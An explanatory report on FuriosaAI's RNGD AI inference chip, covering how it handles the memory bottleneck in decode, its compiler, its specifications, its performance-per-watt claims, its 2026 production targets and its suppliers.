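# FuriosaAI's plan to expand production of its AI inference chip with its 2026 Series D funding

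## What FuriosaAI makes and how such a chip is produced

FuriosaAI is a South Korean company that designs chips for running AI models. In October 2026 it raised $620 million at a valuation of about $2.9 billion, partly to make more of its current chip, RNGD (pronounced "renegade"). It expects to produce 20,000 RNGD units in 2026 and plans more than 40,000 for 2027. These figures come from a company press release, which the trade site Design & Reuse ran under the title *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D*.

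Three engineers who had worked at AMD, Qualcomm and Samsung founded FuriosaAI in 2017, according to a 2024 company press release. Co-founder June Paik, the chief executive, came from Samsung Electronics and AMD, according to the business site Verdict. The company is based in Seoul and has offices in Silicon Valley and Lisbon and, since September 2026, a subsidiary in Singapore, as Kwon (2026) reported in *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화*. RNGD is the company's second chip; the first came out in 2021.

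### Why running a model is mostly a memory problem

For hardware purposes, a language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training finds those numbers and can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference on every request, so the inference bill grows with use, and use is growing fast. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (Niu, Sencer and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's count of over 3.2 quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a month in May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier.

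An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models faster, or with less energy, than a general-purpose processor. The most common kind is the GPU, originally a graphics chip, and Nvidia sells most of the GPUs that data centres use for AI. GPUs can do both training and inference, but FuriosaAI built RNGD only for inference. The argument for an inference-only chip is based on how models generate text.

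A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, which takes a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data and keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so for every token the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again, only to do a little arithmetic with them. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) argue that this makes GPUs and Google's own accelerators inefficient at decode, because they were designed with training in mind. They also point out that the mismatch has been getting worse. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, rose 17-fold.

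By a rough calculation, an RNGD card running a small model for one user would leave its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, and the card must read all of it for each token. The company's product page, *Furiosa RNGD PCIe Card*, lists a bandwidth of 1.5 terabytes a second, so each read takes a little over 9 milliseconds, which limits the user to about 107 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token is about 14 billion operations, which would take one card about 0.05 milliseconds, based on the speed on the company's *Furiosa NXT RNGD Server* page.

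Operators get round this by batching, which means serving many users together so that one reading of the weights yields a token for each of them. Niu and colleagues express the saving in a short formula. The data read per token is

W/B + K × L

where W is the size of the weights, B the number of users in the batch, K the memory that each past token of a conversation takes up, and L the length of that conversation. Batching shrinks only W/B. Every user has a separate history, and the chip must read through it for each new token. Suppose the 7-billion-weight model needs 0.13 megabytes per past token, a common figure for that size, and each conversation is 8,000 tokens long. One user alone costs about 15 gigabytes of reading per token. With sixteen users the figure drops to about 1.9, and more than half of that is history, which no amount of further batching will remove. Long conversations therefore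 keep memory speed important even on a busy machine.

Fetching data from a separate memory chip takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as computing with it, according to an older analysis that *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) relies on. The same paper estimates that reading 14 gigabytes once from the kind of memory used in laptops and phones takes about 2.24 joules. Data-centre memory uses less energy per byte, and batching spreads the energy of each read across several requests, but fetching data still takes more energy than computing with it. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) concludes that, in a chip meant for decode, using power for faster memory produces more tokens than using the same power for extra arithmetic.

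A chip's rated bandwidth is the maximum it can reach, and its actual bandwidth can be much lower. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed single-user decode on four Nvidia GPUs. The slowest, the L4, achieved about 81% of its rated bandwidth. The H100 is rated eleven times higher but achieved 27%, so its actual bandwidth was less than four times the L4's. Only measurement can show how much of its rated bandwidth RNGD delivers.

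FuriosaAI promotes its chip more for its low power use than for its speed. In a January 2026 post, which StorageNewsletter republished as *RNGD Enters Mass Production* (2026), the company wrote that most corporate data centres use air cooling and allow at most 15 kilowatts per rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. It said older GPUs draw 600 watts or more each, while its own card draws 180. A 3-kilowatt server running all year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour uses only about $2,600 of electricity, so the limit per rack probably matters more than the bill to a company whose building can't supply more power. Both matter to operators with thousands of servers. According to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Position* (2026), the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and are projected to use 945 in 2030.

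### From a design to a working server

Like most chip companies, FuriosaAI does not own a factory, because one for advanced chips costs more than ten billion dollars, many times the October round, and goes out of date within years. Foundries manufacture chips to other firms' designs, so many customers share the cost of the plant. TSMC of Taiwan, the largest foundry, makes RNGD.

The first step, design, takes years. Engineers describe the circuits in code, simulate them, and send the finished layout to the foundry, which makes a set of masks (the stencils for printing the circuits) and a few samples. FuriosaAI received its first RNGD samples in May 2024 and had a language model running on them by early June, according to Converge Digest, a trade publication. Mass production began more than a year and a half later, in January 2026.

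For mass production, the foundry prints the design onto wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, 30 centimetres across in modern plants. Each wafer holds dozens of large rectangular chips, which the manufacturer then cuts out. The process node is the generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes have names such as "5-nanometre", the one that KoreaTechDesk, a Korean startup news site, gives for RNGD. A smaller number means more circuitry in the same area, though it no longer corresponds to the size of any particular part. Engineers design a chip for one foundry's node, so a customer who can't get enough wafers there can't simply take the layout to a competitor.

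Some chips on every wafer have defects. Yield is the share that work, and it matters a lot because the customer usually pays for the whole wafer. As a hypothetical example, suppose a wafer holds 80 chips and 60 of them work. The yield is 75%, and 20,000 good chips take 334 wafers. At a 50% yield, they would take 500 wafers and cost about 50% more. Chip companies rarely publish their yields.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which another company makes. HBM is a vertical stack of memory chips with thousands of connections running through it. It sits right beside the processor, so data moves quickly between the two. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. It is hard to make, and taller stacks are harder. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory had been getting cheaper. All memory prices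 then surged in 2026. Each RNGD uses two stacks, so 40,000 units need 80,000.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and the HBM stacks. A packaging plant usually mounts them on a slab of silicon with very fine wiring, because an ordinary circuit board could not carry so many connections over so short a distance. TSMC calls its version of this method CoWoS. Engineers test the chips before packaging, while they are still on the wafer, because packaging a faulty processor wastes two good, expensive memory stacks. They then test the finished package.

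The remaining steps are closer to ordinary electronics manufacturing. A manufacturer, ASUS in RNGD's case, solders the package onto a card, a circuit board with its own power supply parts and cooling that plugs into a standard slot. FuriosaAI's server, a complete computer, holds eight cards, two conventional processors, and ordinary memory and storage, and draws about 3 kilowatts. The 40,000 units for 2027 would fill 5,000 of these servers, which would draw about 15 megawatts in total. The company also sells cards separately for customers to install in servers they already own.

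A small buyer has to commit early to wafers, HBM and advanced packaging. Few suppliers can provide any of them, and FuriosaAI is queuing behind customers who order far more. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) describes HBM and CoWoS packaging as in short supply. Card assembly and servers are easier to book. A wafer on an advanced node typically spends three months or more in the factory, and packaging, testing and assembly add weeks. A card due to reach a customer in June 2027 therefore probably needs a wafer that enters production around the start of that year, in a slot the buyer has already reserved. Suppliers can ask for a deposit when capacity is tight, while the customer may pay only after the servers have arrived and passed its tests. A company that doubles its output therefore has to pay for the larger batch while it is still collecting money for the smaller one, which is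 a large part of why a chip designer without a factory needs hundreds of millions of dollars.

FuriosaAI says it has secured the memory and factory capacity for its 2027 target, as Dina (2026) reported in *FuriosaAI raises $620m at a $2.9bn valuation for its Nvidia rival chips*. "Secured" can mean anything from a contract with a deposit paid to a place in a supplier's forecast.

### What counts as a unit

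Announcements about RNGD use "chips", "cards", "accelerators" and "units" interchangeably. In *FuriosaAI raises $620 million for RNGD*, Peddie (2026) gives figures of 20,000 "accelerators" for 2026 and 40,000 "units" for 2027, and elsewhere calls the product a card. The choice of term makes little difference to RNGD counts because each card carries one processor; the company's server has eight of each. However, KoreaTechDesk reported in February 2026 that FuriosaAI planned a "Renegade+ Max" card with two chips. If the 2027 figure counts chips and includes such cards, the number of cards will be lower than 40,000.

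Units can be counted as produced, shipped or deployed, and each number can be much smaller than the one before. A unit is *produced* when it exists and works, even if it is in a warehouse. It is *shipped* when it has left for a customer, who may have bought it or may only be trying it out. It is *deployed* when it is running someone's real workload in a data centre.

Accounts of the first batch differ on whether it consisted of chips or finished cards, and on who delivered it. Seok, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, wrote in January 2026 that FuriosaAI had received 4,000 chips from TSMC, which would go to customers after ASUS had made them into cards. The company's own post that week said it had received 4,000 "units" from TSMC and ASUS, which sounds like finished cards. Peddie's *The proof is in the shipping* says FuriosaAI "has shipped" 4,000 accelerators, which presents a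 delivery to the company as a delivery by it, and a reader could easily take that for 4,000 sales.

The word "production" has the same problem. In a 2024 post, *Tech giants begin RNGD sampling*, FuriosaAI wrote that the chip "went into production this summer". At the time, the company was delivering servers to early customers for trials, and mass production was more than a year away. The targets of 20,000 and 40,000 are for units produced, not for units that customers will take or switch on.

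In its exhibitor listing for IFA Berlin, a consumer electronics fair, the company describes RNGD as "ramping to 100K+ units in 2026-2027", a figure that doesn't fit any of these definitions. The October targets total a little over 60,000 for the two years, and counting chips instead of cards doesn't explain so large a difference. The listing is undated and gives no yearly breakdown, so the October figures are better targets to hold the company to.

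## The RNGD chip up to 2025, and what is known of its performance

FuriosaAI's first chip, Warboy, ran computer vision models, which recognise objects in images and video. Samsung's foundry made it on a 14-nanometre process. FuriosaAI introduced Warboy in 2021 and entered it in MLPerf, an industry-standard set of speed tests, within three weeks of receiving the silicon. Warboy's next MLPerf result was 113% better, which the company credited to improvements in the compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip. The three-week and 113% figures come from a 2024 press release, MCADCafe's *FuriosaAI Unveils RNGD, A Leading AI Inference Chip*. The same chip can evidently become much faster as its software improves, so its results depend partly on when it was tested.

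With RNGD, the company moved to language models and switched to TSMC as its manufacturer. A typical language model when it planned the chip was Google's BERT, with a few hundred million weights. FuriosaAI wrote in 2025 that it had looked beyond "the BERT-sized models of the time". The models in RNGD's published tests have between 6 and 32 billion weights.

### How the Tensor Contraction Processor works

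FuriosaAI calls RNGD's architecture the Tensor Contraction Processor. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of axes. A list has one axis, a spreadsheet has two, and a stack of spreadsheets has three. The chip contracts two tensors that share an axis by multiplying the matching entries along that axis and adding up the products.

Suppose two users each send two tokens, and the model describes each token with three numbers. The input is then a 2 × 2 × 3 tensor. The weights are a table with three rows and two columns. If one token is (1, 2, 3) and the columns of weights are (4, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0), the results are

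1×4 + 2×0 + 3×1 = 7

1×2 + 2×1 + 3×0 = 4

so the token becomes (7, 4). The same sums for all four tokens give a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor, and the axis of length three has gone. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *TCP*, the company's paper for the computer architecture conference ISCA, write this as ble, ef → blf. The letters stand for users (b), positions in the text (l), the shared axis (e) and outputs (f).

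Multiplying two matrices, or two-axis tables, is the simplest useful case. Most AI chips have circuits that multiply matrices of one fixed size, because a regular grid of multipliers is compact. Their software flattens larger tensors into matrices and cuts those into tiles that fit the grid. FuriosaAI compares its design with a 128 by 128 grid. An axis of length 130 would need two passes through such a grid, and the second would use only 2 of the 128 columns, so nearly half the capacity would be wasted. A smaller grid wastes less capacity at the edges but uses each number in fewer calculations before it has to fetch another.

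RNGD has many small units that software can join together. The chip has eight processing elements, each with 64 working slices. A slice has half a megabyte of its own SRAM (fast on-chip memory), a unit that fetches data, arithmetic circuits, and a unit that stores the results. A network between the slices lets them work as one large unit or as several small ones. Each element also has a 65th slice as a spare, which improves yield because FuriosaAI can still sell some chips with a defective slice.

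Keeping the contraction whole saves energy because it makes it possible to plan how the chip reuses each number it reads. Kim and colleagues give an example from attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the text. They spread 256 tokens over 16 slices, 16 to a slice. The chip reads one token's "query" from SRAM, compares it with the 16 tokens in one slice, and passes it along the network to the next slice, so one read is enough for all 256 comparisons. GPUs also reuse data within their tiles, so the saving over a GPU is far less than 256-fold. RNGD can also send a result to the next calculation without storing it in between.

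Some layer sizes fit the design poorly. One of the layers in LLaMA-2, Meta's language model, has a length that isn't a power of two, so Kim and colleagues had to pad it with unused entries, which reduced efficiency somewhat. The design also doesn't remove the memory bottleneck in decode. They found that RNGD, too, depends mostly on memory bandwidth at that stage.

### What the compiler decides in advance

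A GPU's hardware makes many scheduling decisions while a program runs, including which data to keep in its caches. RNGD's compiler makes most of these decisions before the model starts. It determines how to divide each tensor among the slices and in what order to process the axes. It also determines where to store each result for use by the next operation, and when to start fetching the next weights from HBM. If the timing works, the weights arrive while the chip is still calculating with the previous ones.

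The hardware's behaviour is predictable, so the compiler can compare plans by estimating how long each will take and how much power it will use. In estimates for the attention step, Kim and colleagues found that some plans used noticeably more power than others that took the same time. The number of users and the length of their conversations aren't known in advance, so the compiler leaves those sizes open and the chip's control processors fill them in as requests arrive.

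Most customers would see little of this. According to Peddie, developers can load models from Hugging Face, a public model library, or write them in PyTorch, the usual programming framework. They can then run the models with FuriosaAI's replacement for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Engineers who want to write their own kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations, can use lower-level languages.

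FuriosaAI promises that new models "run well without hand-written kernels". Outside engineers have less experience with its software than with Nvidia's, which they have used for nearly two decades. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents wrote kernels for RNGD, describes the chip and its programming language as "recent and sparsely documented". The limited experience and documentation could slow down a customer whose model the compiler handles badly.

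### Specifications

Kim and colleagues compared RNGD with two Nvidia GPUs, the air-cooled L40S and the larger H100. The table also includes FuriosaAI's figure of 180 watts for the complete RNGD card.

| | RNGD | L40S | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | TSMC 5 nm | TSMC 5 nm | TSMC 4 nm |
| Memory | 48 GB | 48 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 TB/s | 0.86 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 512 trillion | 733 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
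| Rated power | 150 W chip, 180 W card | 350 W | 700 W |

RNGD has 48 gigabytes of memory in two stacks of HBM3. It also has 256 megabytes of SRAM, which is 256 times as fast as the HBM but can hold less than 4% of a 7-billion-weight model at one byte per weight. Models too large for the HBM need more than one card. TechRadar reported a demonstration in which OpenAI's 120-billion-weight gpt-oss model ran on two cards.

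At 180 watts, RNGD has about 8.3 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth per watt, against 4.8 for the H100. Both chips can perform about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt. On paper, RNGD should therefore be about 1.7 times as efficient as an H100 when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, as in decode, but have little or no advantage when arithmetic is the bottleneck, as in the prefill of a long prompt. Real results also depend on how fully each chip uses its resources, and FuriosaAI expects its architecture to help with this.

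The company's two technical papers give different areas for the chip. Kim and colleagues give 632.1 square millimetres, while *FuriosaAI RNGD* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives 653.4. Neither explains the difference. At either size, a 30-centimetre wafer has room for a little over 80 whole chips, before losses to defects.

### FuriosaAI's own tests

In the 2024 paper, Kim and colleagues reported that RNGD generated 2.7 times as many tokens per watt as the H100 and 4.1 times as many as the L40S. The model was LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights, and prompts and answers were about 2,000 tokens each. The H100 was faster, generating 2,230 tokens a second with 32 users in a batch, compared with RNGD's 1,293.

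RNGD had the higher speed per watt because Kim and colleagues divided its speed by 150 watts and the H100's by 700. These are the chips' rated power limits; the company had found it hard to measure how much power the GPUs actually used. The Nvidia speeds came from Nvidia's published results. Using the RNGD card's 180 watts instead of the chip's 150 would cut its advantage over the H100 from 2.7 times to about 2.3. Kim and colleagues don't say whether RNGD's speeds came from a finished chip or a simulation, and the first samples had arrived only weeks before the conference.

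Choi and colleagues had a better basis for their comparison because they measured RNGD's power draw. They used MLPerf's test for GPT-J, an older language model with 6 billion weights. RNGD processed 12.0 queries a second at 185 watts. An L40S, which they also measured, processed 12.3 at 320 watts, so RNGD processed 69% more queries per watt. For the H100, they took a published MLPerf result of 31.1 queries a second and assumed that the chip drew its full 700 watts. On that assumption, RNGD processed 46% more queries per watt than the H100.

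That last figure depends heavily on the assumption. The L40S drew about 91% of its rated power in the test. If the H100 did the same, RNGD would lead by about a third, and if the H100 drew 480 watts, RNGD would have no lead. The article also labels the results "Unverified by MLPerf".

In an early test with Llama 3.1, a newer Meta model with 8 billion weights, Choi and colleagues measured 3,265 tokens a second at 181 watts, or 18 tokens per joule. The chip alone drew 159 watts, slightly above its rating. The card roughly met the speed promised in the 2024 press release, which was 2,000 to 3,000 tokens a second for models of around 10 billion weights.

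In December 2024, between the two papers, DIGITIMES Asia put RNGD's power efficiency at 100% above the H100's. The three figures don't come from the same test, so they can't show a trend. The company measured its own card's power only for the lowest figure, 46%.

### What the rest of the server adds

Eight cards at 180 watts each draw 1.44 kilowatts, but the server that holds them draws about 3 kilowatts. The rest goes to other components, including the fans, and to losses in the power supplies. Each card's share of the server's power is therefore about 375 watts, so an efficiency figure based on the card alone is about twice the figure for the whole server. The 18 tokens per joule for Llama 3.1 would become about 8.7, assuming that eight cards are eight times as fast as one.

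GPU servers have the same problem. Nvidia rates its own eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, of which the GPUs account for 5.6. Applied to the GPT-J results, the choice of what to count makes a large difference:

| Power counted | RNGD | H100 | RNGD's lead per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator only, for both | 185 W | 700 W | 46% |
| Share of the server, for both | 375 W | 1,275 W | 31% |
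| Card only for RNGD, share of the server for the H100 | 185 W | 1,275 W | 166% |

The comparison in the last row is unfair but easy to make by accident, because most descriptions of RNGD use the 180-watt figure. A performance-per-watt claim means little until the company says which power figure it used.

### The LG AI Research test

The best-known customer result comes from LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the Korean conglomerate LG. In July 2025 FuriosaAI announced that RNGD had achieved 2.25 times the performance per watt of "a GPU-based solution" there. LG had tested the chip with the 7.8-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions of its own language model, EXAONE 3.5, each handling texts of up to about 4,000 or 32,000 tokens. The evaluation took seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Challenger FuriosaAI Scores First Major Customer LG* (2025). Converge Digest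 reported two years, perhaps counting from LG's first announcement that it would evaluate the chip.

The announcement doesn't name the GPU or give a batch size for the 2.25 figure. On latency, the time users wait for a response, it says only that RNGD met LG's requirements. It is also unclear whether LG counted the power of cards or of servers. In its funding post later that month, FuriosaAI called the competitors "legacy GPUs", which suggests that they were not current models even in 2025. FuriosaAI's *LG CNS deploys RNGD for cloud inference* later called them "traditional hardware".

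The test is still some evidence of the chip's performance, because LG was choosing hardware for its own services and ran its own models. Kijeong Jeon, a product lead at LG AI Research, praised the chip's real-world performance and described the integration as "surprisingly straightforward". However, LG had a commercial interest in the chip, because the two companies also planned to offer RNGD servers to other businesses together.

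FuriosaAI reported that four cards in one server, working for a single user, ran the 32-billion-weight model at 60 tokens a second with the shorter text limit and 50 with the longer one. These speeds can be used to estimate how much of its rated memory bandwidth RNGD delivers. Four cards have a combined bandwidth of 6 terabytes a second. At two bytes per weight, they must read 64 gigabytes for each token, which allows at most 94 tokens a second, so 60 would be 64% of the maximum. At one byte per weight, it would be 32%. The company doesn't say which applies, and some of the loss must come from the cards exchanging results with each other.

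It also reported that a rack of RNGD servers could generate 3.75 times as many EXAONE tokens as a GPU rack with the same power limit. This ratio is higher than 2.25 because of how the servers fit into the rack. FuriosaAI's server datasheet, which does name the GPU, claims that five RNGD servers in a 15-kilowatt rack generate 3.5 times as many tokens as one H100 server when running Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The five servers use the full 15 kilowatts, while the H100 server leaves almost 5 kilowatts unused, which is too little for a second H100 server.

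The ratio depends on the rack's power limit. A 21-kilowatt rack would hold seven RNGD servers or two H100 servers, and the advantage would drop to about 2.5 times. An H100 server wouldn't fit in an 8-kilowatt rack. According to TechRadar, FuriosaAI said most data centres are limited to 8 kilowatts per rack or less, though the company gave the limit as 15 kilowatts in its January 2026 post.

The datasheet figure also implies that one RNGD card does 70% of the work of an H100, compared with 39% in the GPT-J test. Better software and a different model could explain part of that gap, but it is unclear how much.

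### The claims of 2026

In September 2026 Paik said RNGD was about 1.3 to 2 times as cost-efficient as GPUs such as Nvidia's H200 (권, 2026, *퓨리오사AI "에이수스와 NPU 카드 넘어 AI 인프라로 협력 확대"*, ZDNet Korea). He called this an in-house estimate and gave no model, prices or electricity costs. Cost efficiency differs from performance per watt because it normally includes the price of the hardware, so a cheap chip can be more cost-efficient even if it is much slower.

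The H200 has 4.8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 3.2 times as much as RNGD. If speed is proportional to bandwidth, an RNGD card would have to cost 16% to 24% as much as an H200 to buy and run for Paik's range to hold. The company's website also advertises a customer story with a 40% lower total cost of ownership. That would be about 1.7 times the cost efficiency, which is within Paik's range, but this figure also comes from the company.

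When FuriosaAI announced the funding in October, it claimed that RNGD matches the throughput of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 with the same number of cards and serves twice as many users per kilowatt. Peddie objected that the company named no model, batch size, numerical precision or latency target, and advised buyers to treat the figures as vendor claims until independent tests confirm them. Rojas (2026), in *A Seoul chip startup closed a $620 million round this fall*, pointed out that the RTX Pro 6000 is a workstation-class product, not one of Nvidia's top data-centre accelerators. FuriosaAI does not appear to have answered the criticism, and no independent test of the claim seems to have been published by early December 2026.

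The missing details could change the result. A looser latency target lets a card serve more users at once. The RTX Pro 6000 has 96 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as RNGD, so it would have more room left for users' conversations after loading a large model. Precision also matters, because weights stored at one byte each take half as long to read as weights stored at two bytes.

The claim is plausible for some workloads. The two cards have similar memory bandwidth, so they may well decode at similar speeds. Nvidia sells the RTX Pro 6000 in versions rated between 300 and 600 watts. If RNGD matched the 600-watt version's speed, it would be 3.3 times as efficient, counting only the cards' power. A server with eight of those GPUs and the same 1.56 kilowatts of other equipment would draw 6.36 kilowatts, which would make RNGD's advantage 2.1 times. "Twice as many users per kilowatt" therefore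 fits a comparison of whole servers. If the 300-watt version were just as fast, RNGD's advantage per server would be only 1.3 times.

Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reported Nvidia's own measurements showing that Vera Rubin NVL72, its newest rack-scale system, achieved up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous generation on AI agent workloads. The system is liquid-cooled and draws well over 100 kilowatts, so a company with ordinary air-cooled racks can't install it. For that company, the RTX Pro 6000 is a reasonable comparison for RNGD. An operator building a new data centre can choose Vera Rubin, and FuriosaAI's published figures don't show how RNGD compares with it.

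## The start of mass production in 2026 and the companies that make the parts

FuriosaAI dates RNGD's mass production from late January 2026, when it announced that it had received the first 4,000 units. TSMC must have started making them by autumn 2025, because wafers spend about three months in the factory before packaging. Seok reported that cards would start shipping to customers that week, so ASUS had probably assembled at least some of the cards by then.

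In December 2024, Paik told a forum at Seoul National University that mass-production sales would begin in the second quarter of 2025, according to the Asia Business Daily. The first large delivery came seven to ten months later than he had predicted. Part of the delay may have come from LG, which was still evaluating the chip when Paik spoke and announced its approval only in July 2025. A small company has good reason not to pay for thousands of chips until its first big customer has approved them.

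### How many units FuriosaAI has made

At the end of February, KoreaTechDesk reported that RNGD output was about 1,000 units a month and that FuriosaAI planned to reach 2,000 to 3,000 a month by the end of the year. Whether these rates are enough to meet the 2026 target of 20,000 units depends on how fast output rises and whether the January batch counts towards the total, since TSMC did most of the work on it in 2025.

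| Monthly output, February to December | Total without the January batch | Total with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1,000 | 11,000 | 15,000 |
| Rises evenly to 2,000 | 16,500 | 20,500 |
| Rises evenly to 3,000 | 22,000 | 26,000 |

The target fits the plan reported in February only if output at least doubles early enough in the year. If output stayed at 1,000 a month until September and then rose to 2,000, the total would be only 18,000, including the January batch.

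FuriosaAI has kept to the figure of 20,000 since then. Industry sources gave 이 (2026) the same number in July for *퓨리오사AI, NPU 내년 '4만장' 2배 증산…엔비디아 독점에 도전*, and the company repeated it when it announced its funding in October. The number stayed the same for ten months, possibly because FuriosaAI placed one fixed-size order with TSMC, though the company hasn't described its orders.

The October forecast is more reliable than the January one because, by late October, the wafers for almost every unit due in 2026 must already have been in production or finished. After that, a shortage of wafer capacity could no longer reduce the total, although poor yield, late memory deliveries or a backlog at the packaging plant still could.

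FuriosaAI does not appear to have published how many units it made in 2026, or to have announced any batch after the first. The only figures for actual output are the 4,000 units delivered in January and the rate of 1,000 a month in February, which together account for about a quarter of the target.

### The four known suppliers

| Supplier | Based in | Work on RNGD | Who has said so |
|---|---|---|---|
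| TSMC | Taiwan | Makes the processor on its 5-nanometre process; provides the packaging technology | FuriosaAI |
| GUC | Taiwan | Physical design, package design, testing, manufacturing logistics | FuriosaAI and GUC |
| SK hynix | South Korea | HBM3 memory | FuriosaAI calls it a partner; a reporter names it as the maker of the memory |
| ASUS | Taiwan | Makes the cards | FuriosaAI and ASUS |

Neither FuriosaAI nor any of the four suppliers appears to have disclosed how long the contracts run, what volumes they guarantee, what the parts cost or whether FuriosaAI paid in advance. Chip companies usually keep such details private, but without them outsiders can't tell whether the suppliers are bound to deliver or just have a friendly relationship with FuriosaAI.

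### TSMC and GUC

Bloomberg reported in October that TSMC was making 20,000 RNGD chips in 2026, according to Dina. That number matches FuriosaAI's own target, but Dina doesn't say whether Bloomberg got it from TSMC. If it came from FuriosaAI, the report doesn't independently confirm the target.

The order is tiny by TSMC's standards. TSMC's factories can process more than 15 million 30-centimetre wafers a year. At the hypothetical 75% yield used earlier, FuriosaAI would need 334 wafers, or about one in every 45,000 of that annual capacity.

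Small customers often reach TSMC through a design-service firm, and FuriosaAI used Global Unichip Corporation (GUC). According to a joint announcement in July 2024, FuriosaAI designed the architecture and GUC turned it into a physical layout of 40 billion transistors (FuriosaAI, 2024). GUC also integrated the HBM, designed the package around TSMC's CoWoS technology, and handled testing and manufacturing logistics. Paik credited GUC with keeping the project on schedule, and GUC's president, Sean Tai, said his firm looked forward to supporting later products.

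*Global UniChip Corp*, a page in TSMC's directory of partner firms, lists the same range of services for Global UniChip (GUC), including "turn-key manufacturing". Under a turnkey arrangement, the design-service firm commonly orders the wafers from the foundry and sells finished chips to the customer. If FuriosaAI buys RNGD this way, its contract is with GUC, and GUC holds the place in TSMC's queue. FuriosaAI hasn't said whether it does. In its January 2026 announcement, it credited TSMC and ASUS with the delivery but didn't mention GUC, so GUC's part in the current production is unclear.

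It is also not publicly known who carries out each step of RNGD's packaging. TSMC normally joins the processor and memory itself, but it sometimes has outside firms do the last step, attaching that assembly to its base.

### Why a Korean company has its chip made in Taiwan

Samsung, which made FuriosaAI's first chip, is the obvious domestic alternative. It has a foundry, makes HBM and offers advanced packaging, so in principle it could supply nearly everything in RNGD's package. FuriosaAI doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it left Samsung.

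TrendForce's *South Korean AI IC Design Companies Shifting to Dual-Foundry Model* (2024) relayed a ZDNet Korea report that two more Korean AI chip designers, DeepX and Mobilint, had also taken new designs to TSMC. Industry experts quoted in that report said Samsung needed to serve small chip designers better and not just pursue large clients. They pointed out that TSMC had grown by working closely with small firms. TrendForce put TSMC's share of the world foundry market at 62.3% in the second quarter of 2024 and Samsung's at 11.5%.

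ZDNet Korea presented the moves as diversification, with companies choosing a different foundry for each chip to improve performance and spread risk. Anton Shilov was sceptical in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's foundry customers reportedly flock to TSMC*, because all three companies had gone to TSMC for newer products. He speculated that TSMC might offer better yields, support and prices, but the companies had not told him this. He acknowledged that FuriosaAI's two chips serve different purposes, so the company could reasonably have picked the best foundry for each.

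FuriosaAI's chip manufacturing is barely diversified. Only TSMC makes RNGD, so using Samsung for an old vision chip does not protect RNGD's supply. Wccftech, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reported that FuriosaAI had stopped ordering from Samsung altogether.

Packaging may have mattered as much as the process node in FuriosaAI's choice of partners. According to TrendForce, RNGD was the first Korean AI chip to use CoWoS with HBM3. GUC had already worked with that combination, and a company attempting its first chip with HBM would have wanted that experience. This is an inference from the partners FuriosaAI chose, though, and TSMC's price could have been the deciding factor.

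### SK hynix and the memory

SK hynix very likely supplies the HBM3 memory in FuriosaAI's RNGD card. In its January announcement, republished by StorageNewsletter, FuriosaAI named TSMC and SK hynix, a memory maker, as close partners in its manufacturing and supply chain, but it didn't say what SK hynix supplies. In May, Seok wrote that the card uses "SK Hynix's HBM3", in an article about another FuriosaAI announcement. Neither statement comes from SK hynix, and neither rules out a second supplier.

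At two memory stacks per card, the first 4,000 units needed 8,000 stacks, and the full year's target needs 40,000. Nvidia's B200 GPU carries eight stacks of a newer type, so about 5,000 of those GPUs use as many stacks as FuriosaAI needs for all of 2026. Nvidia's largest customers put many times that number of GPUs into a single data centre. As with wafers, FuriosaAI's order is too small to have much effect on a busy supplier's sales.

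People in the industry have doubts about this. One told 전 (2026), in *퓨리오사AI, 3세대 칩에 HBM 12개 탑재...HBM 물량 조달 어떻게?*, that even large companies were struggling to get HBM and questioned how a startup would manage. A FuriosaAI representative replied that the problem would solve itself once the company had a competitive product on the market. Both were talking about the third-generation chip, which needs twelve stacks, but the reply isn't very reassuring for RNGD either, because FuriosaAI has to obtain the memory before it can sell the cards that are supposed to make it an attractive customer.

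However, FuriosaAI got enough memory for the January batch and has not reported any shortage in 2026. It may have ordered the memory for this year's cards before the market became so tight.

### ASUS and the cards

ASUS has talked more openly about its role than any other supplier. Paik and Paul Ju, the senior vice president who runs ASUS's infrastructure business, gave a joint interview to 권 in Seoul on 3 September 2026. Paik said ASUS had played a large part in bringing the RNGD card to market and producing it in volume. He considered its manufacturing experience decisive in turning a chip into a complicated card that works in a real server, and then in making thousands of those cards.

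Ju said FuriosaAI is strong in chips and ASUS in complete systems, and that the two could combine those strengths in choosing components, for example. Kwon also listed manufacturing, component sourcing and a global supply chain among the things ASUS brings. One missing part can delay a whole batch of cards, and ASUS buys such parts for its own servers and graphics cards in far larger quantities than FuriosaAI could.

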